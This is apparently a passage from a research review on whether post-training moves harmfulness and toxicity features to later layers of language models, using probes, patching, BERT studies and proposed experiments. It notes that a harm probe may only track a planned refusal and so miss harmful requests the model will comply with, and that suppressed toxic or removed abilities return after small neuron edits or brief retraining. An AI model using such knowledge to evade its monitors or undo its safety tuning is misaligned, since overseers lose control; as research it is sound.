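Fine-tuning kept the late layers organised by answer, whereas the original model lost that organisation. But adding a few examples to the prompt did nearly the same without changing the weights, so the loss may depend on the prompt as much as on training. Clustering is also a stricter test than a linear probe because, as Doimo and colleagues point out, a linear boundary can separate the answers even when they form no distinct clusters.

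Sinha and colleagues make the most specific published claim of relocation in their review of earlier work, where they write that DPO makes toxic features harder to read in early layers and shifts them to later ones. They cite *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), but that paper contains no such result. Lee and colleagues trained a single toxicity probe, on the last layer of GPT2-medium before DPO, and it reached 94% accuracy. They never probed the model after DPO.

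They used the probe to find weights in the MLPs that push the model towards toxic words. The strongest ones they list are in layers 12 to 19 of 24, which may be where the idea of "later layers" comes from. Those weights existed before DPO and hardly changed during it. Waldis and colleagues did probe DPO-trained models layer by layer, and accuracy fell most in the upper layers, the opposite of what we would expect if the features had moved towards the output.

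### Later use

If the feature stays in the same layers and only its conversion into words happens later, the probe curve should not change, but the lens readout and the patching peak should both move towards the output. Zhou's six pairs and Lu and colleagues' Qwen3-0.6B pair fit this explanation best, within the limits already described.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, propose a mechanism that would produce this pattern. In the base, supervised and DPO versions of OLMo-2, they saved each prompt's hidden state at the last token of an instruction, such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color." They then inserted it into a run that contained only a filler token and the query, and measured how far the right answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens.

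The inserted state was often enough to recover the task, and a linear probe could tell the tasks apart with more than 98% accuracy. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that a base model already builds these "instruction vectors", and that instruction tuning adds the ability to use them to select which later components process the query. That would be a pure case of later use, in which the same information stays in the same place and later components use it in a new way.

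The evidence for the claim about tuning is weaker than the evidence for the vectors. The analysis of attention heads compares tasks in the 1-billion-parameter models. The heads behave almost identically across tasks in layers 0 to 3 and then diverge. This shows where tasks separate but does not isolate what tuning added.

Their results also raise a problem for patching. Inserting the saved states at two layers at once, such as 3 and 7, often helped more than the sum of the two separate effects. A sweep that patches one layer at a time can therefore undervalue both layers and misplace the peak. Lu and colleagues and Chaudhury both used sweeps of this kind to find the patching peaks they report.

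### Planned response

A chat model's first word depends on whether it will help or refuse, so that outcome has to be largely determined by the end of the request. A probe for harmful requests could therefore reach high accuracy in the late layers by detecting the coming refusal. The base model doesn't routinely refuse, so its late layers would lack this signal, and post-training would appear to have moved the harmfulness feature later.

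To tell the two apart, researchers need requests where harm and refusal disagree. Suppose an invented tuned model responds to 100 requests like this:

| | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless request | 5 | 45 |

A probe that detects only the plan would label 90 of the 100 requests correctly and so look like a good harm probe, but it would mislabel all ten requests where the plan and the harm label disagree. Harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, are an easy way to collect such cases.

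Fine-tuning can organise late layers around the coming output. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b on MMLU until they were about as accurate as the original models given five worked examples in the prompt. The answer letter is the next token the model has to write. In late layers, the fine-tuned models' clusters matched the answer letters with scores of 0.25 and 0.2, compared with less than 0.05 for the models given examples.

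The explanation fits the harmful-content sweep less well. BeaverTails texts already include an answer, so at the end of the text the model has no request left to refuse. A planned refusal should also help most with content that chat models reliably refuse, but at layer 32 the tuned model scored almost no higher than the base model on child abuse or on drugs and weapons. The base model's scores on these were already high, though, so there was little room for a gain.

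This concern is more serious for a monitor that runs while the model is writing, as Uehara and colleagues intend theirs to. If such a monitor depends on the model's plan to refuse, it would fail on the harmful requests that the model is about to comply with, which matter most.

### Input format

If the chat template or the token position causes the late shift, the shift should disappear when both models get identical tokens and are probed at the same position. This is the simplest explanation to test, but it is hard to rule out from published results because many comparisons give the template only to the tuned model.

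Removing the template roughly halved Zhou's delay on the tuned model's own text, so the format explains a good part of that result but not all of it. For probe peaks, the best evidence that context matters comes from experiments that don't change the weights. Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters in early layers with the 57 subjects of the MMLU questions. With no examples in Llama3-8b's prompt, the match stayed below 0.27 on a broad plateau until layer 13. With five examples, it rose to 0.82 in a single narrow peak around layer 3.

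Text placed before the question moved the best layer much closer to the input. To explain a late shift, a chat template, which is much shorter and carries less information, would have to move the peak later. The random strings that Jin and colleagues put before their inputs moved the levelling-off point later, so a shift in either direction is possible.

Sinha and colleagues mention crosscoder work which found that chat tuning adds features tied to the chat template's tokens. A probe on the last template token would detect these features only in the tuned model, so comparing it with the base model would be unfair at any layer.

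### Wrappers near the output

The relocation, later-use and planned-response explanations all depend on post-training acting mainly near the output. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, suggest why it might act there. They used small transformers trained on artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what each model had learned.

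In their main experiment, a model learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that usually or always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The simplest solution is to keep counting *a* and add 1. When *b* had been rare in the original training, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings with this pattern, which suggests that they had learned the shortcut.

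Jain and colleagues looked for the old ability in three ways:

- They removed neurons. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring back the counting of *a*.
- They put a linear probe on every layer. It recovered the count of *a* with much the same curve as in the original model, except when *b* had been rare and the learning rate was higher.
- They retrained the model to count *a*. It reached perfect accuracy within about 3,000 steps even in the least favourable case, against 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count *b*.

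They call the small added part a wrapper and report often finding it in the latter half of the network. A wrapper changes the output in late layers but doesn't move the probe curve. If post-training adds a wrapper, we should therefore expect the model to use the features later, but this is evidence against the features themselves having moved.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took language models trained on simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing stories with a twist. Probes could still detect twists in the middle layers. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the method. A model that had never seen twists in its original training reached 31%.

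The learning rate affects how far this applies to chat models. Wrappers were clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the original learning rate, and the old ability degraded more at a tenth. OLMo 2's instruction tuning falls between the two, with a peak learning rate that is a thirtieth of its base-training rate.

### Small changes in every layer

Lee and colleagues got a different result when they used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic. The average toxicity score of its continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, including the MLP weights that promote toxic words.

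The small changes in many layers added up to an offset that moved the hidden states out of the region where those MLP weights become active. To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, which widened the region. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above its original value.

In both studies the old ability survives and the model bypasses it, but the studies differ on where the bypass happens. Lee and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from the KL-divergence penalty in many preference methods, which penalizes a tuned model for moving away from its starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it may be able to make large changes in a few late layers.

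There are reasons to doubt this. The penalty applies to the model's output probabilities, so a large edit confined to the last layers could satisfy it as well as many small edits. DPO's loss doesn't contain a separate KL term, though its frozen reference copy has a similar but indirect effect. Lee and colleagues also trained with a learning rate of 0.000001 and stopped after about 6,000 pairs, which would keep weight changes small under almost any loss.

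SimPO drops the reference copy, so it allows a rough check. If the reference copy kept changes small, SimPO should have changed Sinha and colleagues' models more than DPO did. But in their probes, DPO lowered accuracy in two of the three model families, while SimPO hardly changed it in any. This is only mild evidence against the idea, because probe accuracy is a poor measure of weight change.

Later results on larger models fit neither account neatly. Supervised tuning changed the weights of OLMo2-13B in every layer, about twice as much in the last layers as in the first. These changes are more spread out than a wrapper and less even than Lee and colleagues' offset. Zhou's experiments with split models are a more direct test. A wrapper should work on top of the untouched base model, but in five general-purpose pairs the tuned late layers lost more than two thirds of their effect when placed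 there. Only the mathematics model OpenMath2 behaved like a wrapper.

### Earlier evidence from BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* that fine-tuning BERT mostly changes its upper layers. They tuned the 12-layer model on three tasks and compared its hidden states with the original's, using a measure similar to CKA. Tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or to find the answer to a question in a passage, changed mainly the top layers. Tuning it to work out the grammatical structure of a sentence changed the model from about layer 5 onwards.

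The layer where the changes begin therefore depends on what the task needs. Zhou's training runs with an invented format code also support this. Instruction tuning might then act in late layers to change the tone and format of answers, and in earlier layers to teach skills that the base model lacks.

Merchant and colleagues also probed for eight linguistic properties, including parts of speech and the roles of words in a sentence. Tuning on the two shallower tasks lowered the score on each property by at most 2.9 points. A BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the original, so nearly all the information survived tuning. A separate probe for grammatical structure showed small losses, mostly at the final layer.

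Losses of this kind would, if anything, move the peak for grammar towards the input. Post-training may then shift different features in different directions, depending on whether the new task needs them near the output. Chat training rewards a model for recognising harmfulness, but mostly relies on grammar the model has already learned.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) also reports that fine-tuning mainly changes the higher layers, and that even these change only slightly. BERT is a limited guide to chat models because each fine-tuned version had a new output layer for one task and did not hold conversations.

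### Predictions side by side

The table lists what each explanation predicts when researchers compare a tuned model with its own base:

| Explanation | Probe curve | Lens readout | Patching peak | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Same in both | Same | Same | Could explain Qwen2-1.5B, whose base no one tested |
| Relocation | Falls early, rises late | Later | Later | Weak: the early fall in Qwen3.5-9B consists of false alarms |
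| Retention | Same until the base declines, then higher | Little change | Little change, unless the model uses the retained feature | Answer clusters in Llama3-70b, and part of the Qwen3.5-9B gap |
| Later use | Same | Later | Later | Zhou's six pairs, the Qwen3-0.6B pair, the wrappers of Jain and colleagues |
| Planned response | Rises late, and follows the response when harm and refusal disagree | Refusal words appear late | Late patches switch between refusing and answering | Answer clusters in smaller models, but a poor fit to BeaverTails |
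| Input format | Differences vanish with identical tokens | Differences shrink or vanish | Differences shrink or vanish | Accounts for about half of Zhou's delay on tuned text |

Probe curves alone cannot show whether a feature accumulates across layers or is used later. Nor can we tell from the peak layer alone whether post-training moved the feature or preserved it into later layers. Three experiments would resolve most of the remaining ambiguity.

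### Applying the base model's probe to the tuned model

The first experiment trains a probe on the base model at each layer, then tests it unchanged on the tuned model at the same layer, next to a probe refitted on the tuned model. The possible results have different meanings:

- If the old probe still works, the feature is in the same place and in much the same format.
- If the old probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, tuning changed the format and left the information readable.
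- If both fail at the old layer and a refitted probe succeeds at a later one, the feature has relocated.

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) describes probes for the semantic classes of words that were trained on the original BERT, applied to fine-tuned versions, and then retrained on those versions. Fine-tuning affected the top layers most, especially when measured with the original probes, so the format near the output had evidently changed more than the information had. Wu and colleagues' averages for tool choice in Gemma 3 4B showed a similar pattern at the last layer.

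The result would be easier to interpret if researchers subtracted each model's average hidden state before applying the old probe, which removes any constant offset, such as the one DPO produced in GPT2-medium. It would also help to test the base model's probe on the base model's own later layers, for example a layer-12 probe on layer 20. Hidden states carry features forward, so the old probe may work at later layers in both models, and only the amount by which it works better in the tuned model would be evidence of a move.

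### Following one model through its checkpoints

The second experiment repeats the probe sweep at several points during post-training. Under relocation, accuracy should fall in the early layers while it rises in the late ones, whereas under retention it should rise in the late layers without falling in the early ones. If the probe detects a planned response, the late rise should begin when refusals enter the training data, and a stage without refusals should not change the curve.

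OLMo-2 suits this because its developers released the base, supervised and DPO versions separately, which is why Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose it. Doimo and colleagues have already followed a model through successive checkpoints, but their measure does not identify any feature. For each checkpoint, they measured the share of a text's nearest neighbours that were the same as in the starting model. At the end of training, this share dropped from 0.5 to roughly 0.3 between layers 13 and 17 of Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b, and from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 of Llama3-70b. The second half of the network changed most, in line with the studies of weights and activations. Probing for a labelled feature at the same checkpoints would show whether that feature moved.

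### Identical tokens, with and without the template

The third experiment is the template check suggested earlier for the harmful-content sweep. Running each text through the base and tuned models, with and without the chat template, gives four probe curves. The difference between the two models on plain text is the effect of the weights, and the difference between the tuned model's two curves is the effect of the template on that model. The difference between the base model's two curves shows how much the extra tokens can change without any chat training.

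The probe should read at least the last token of the text and the last token of the template in every run. If a late peak appears only at the template token, the tuned model may have learned to gather the information for its judgement there, and a monitor would have to read that token to benefit.

This experiment needs no new training beyond the probes. The other two are worth running only if the shift remains when the tokens match, because otherwise relocation and retention have no shift to explain.
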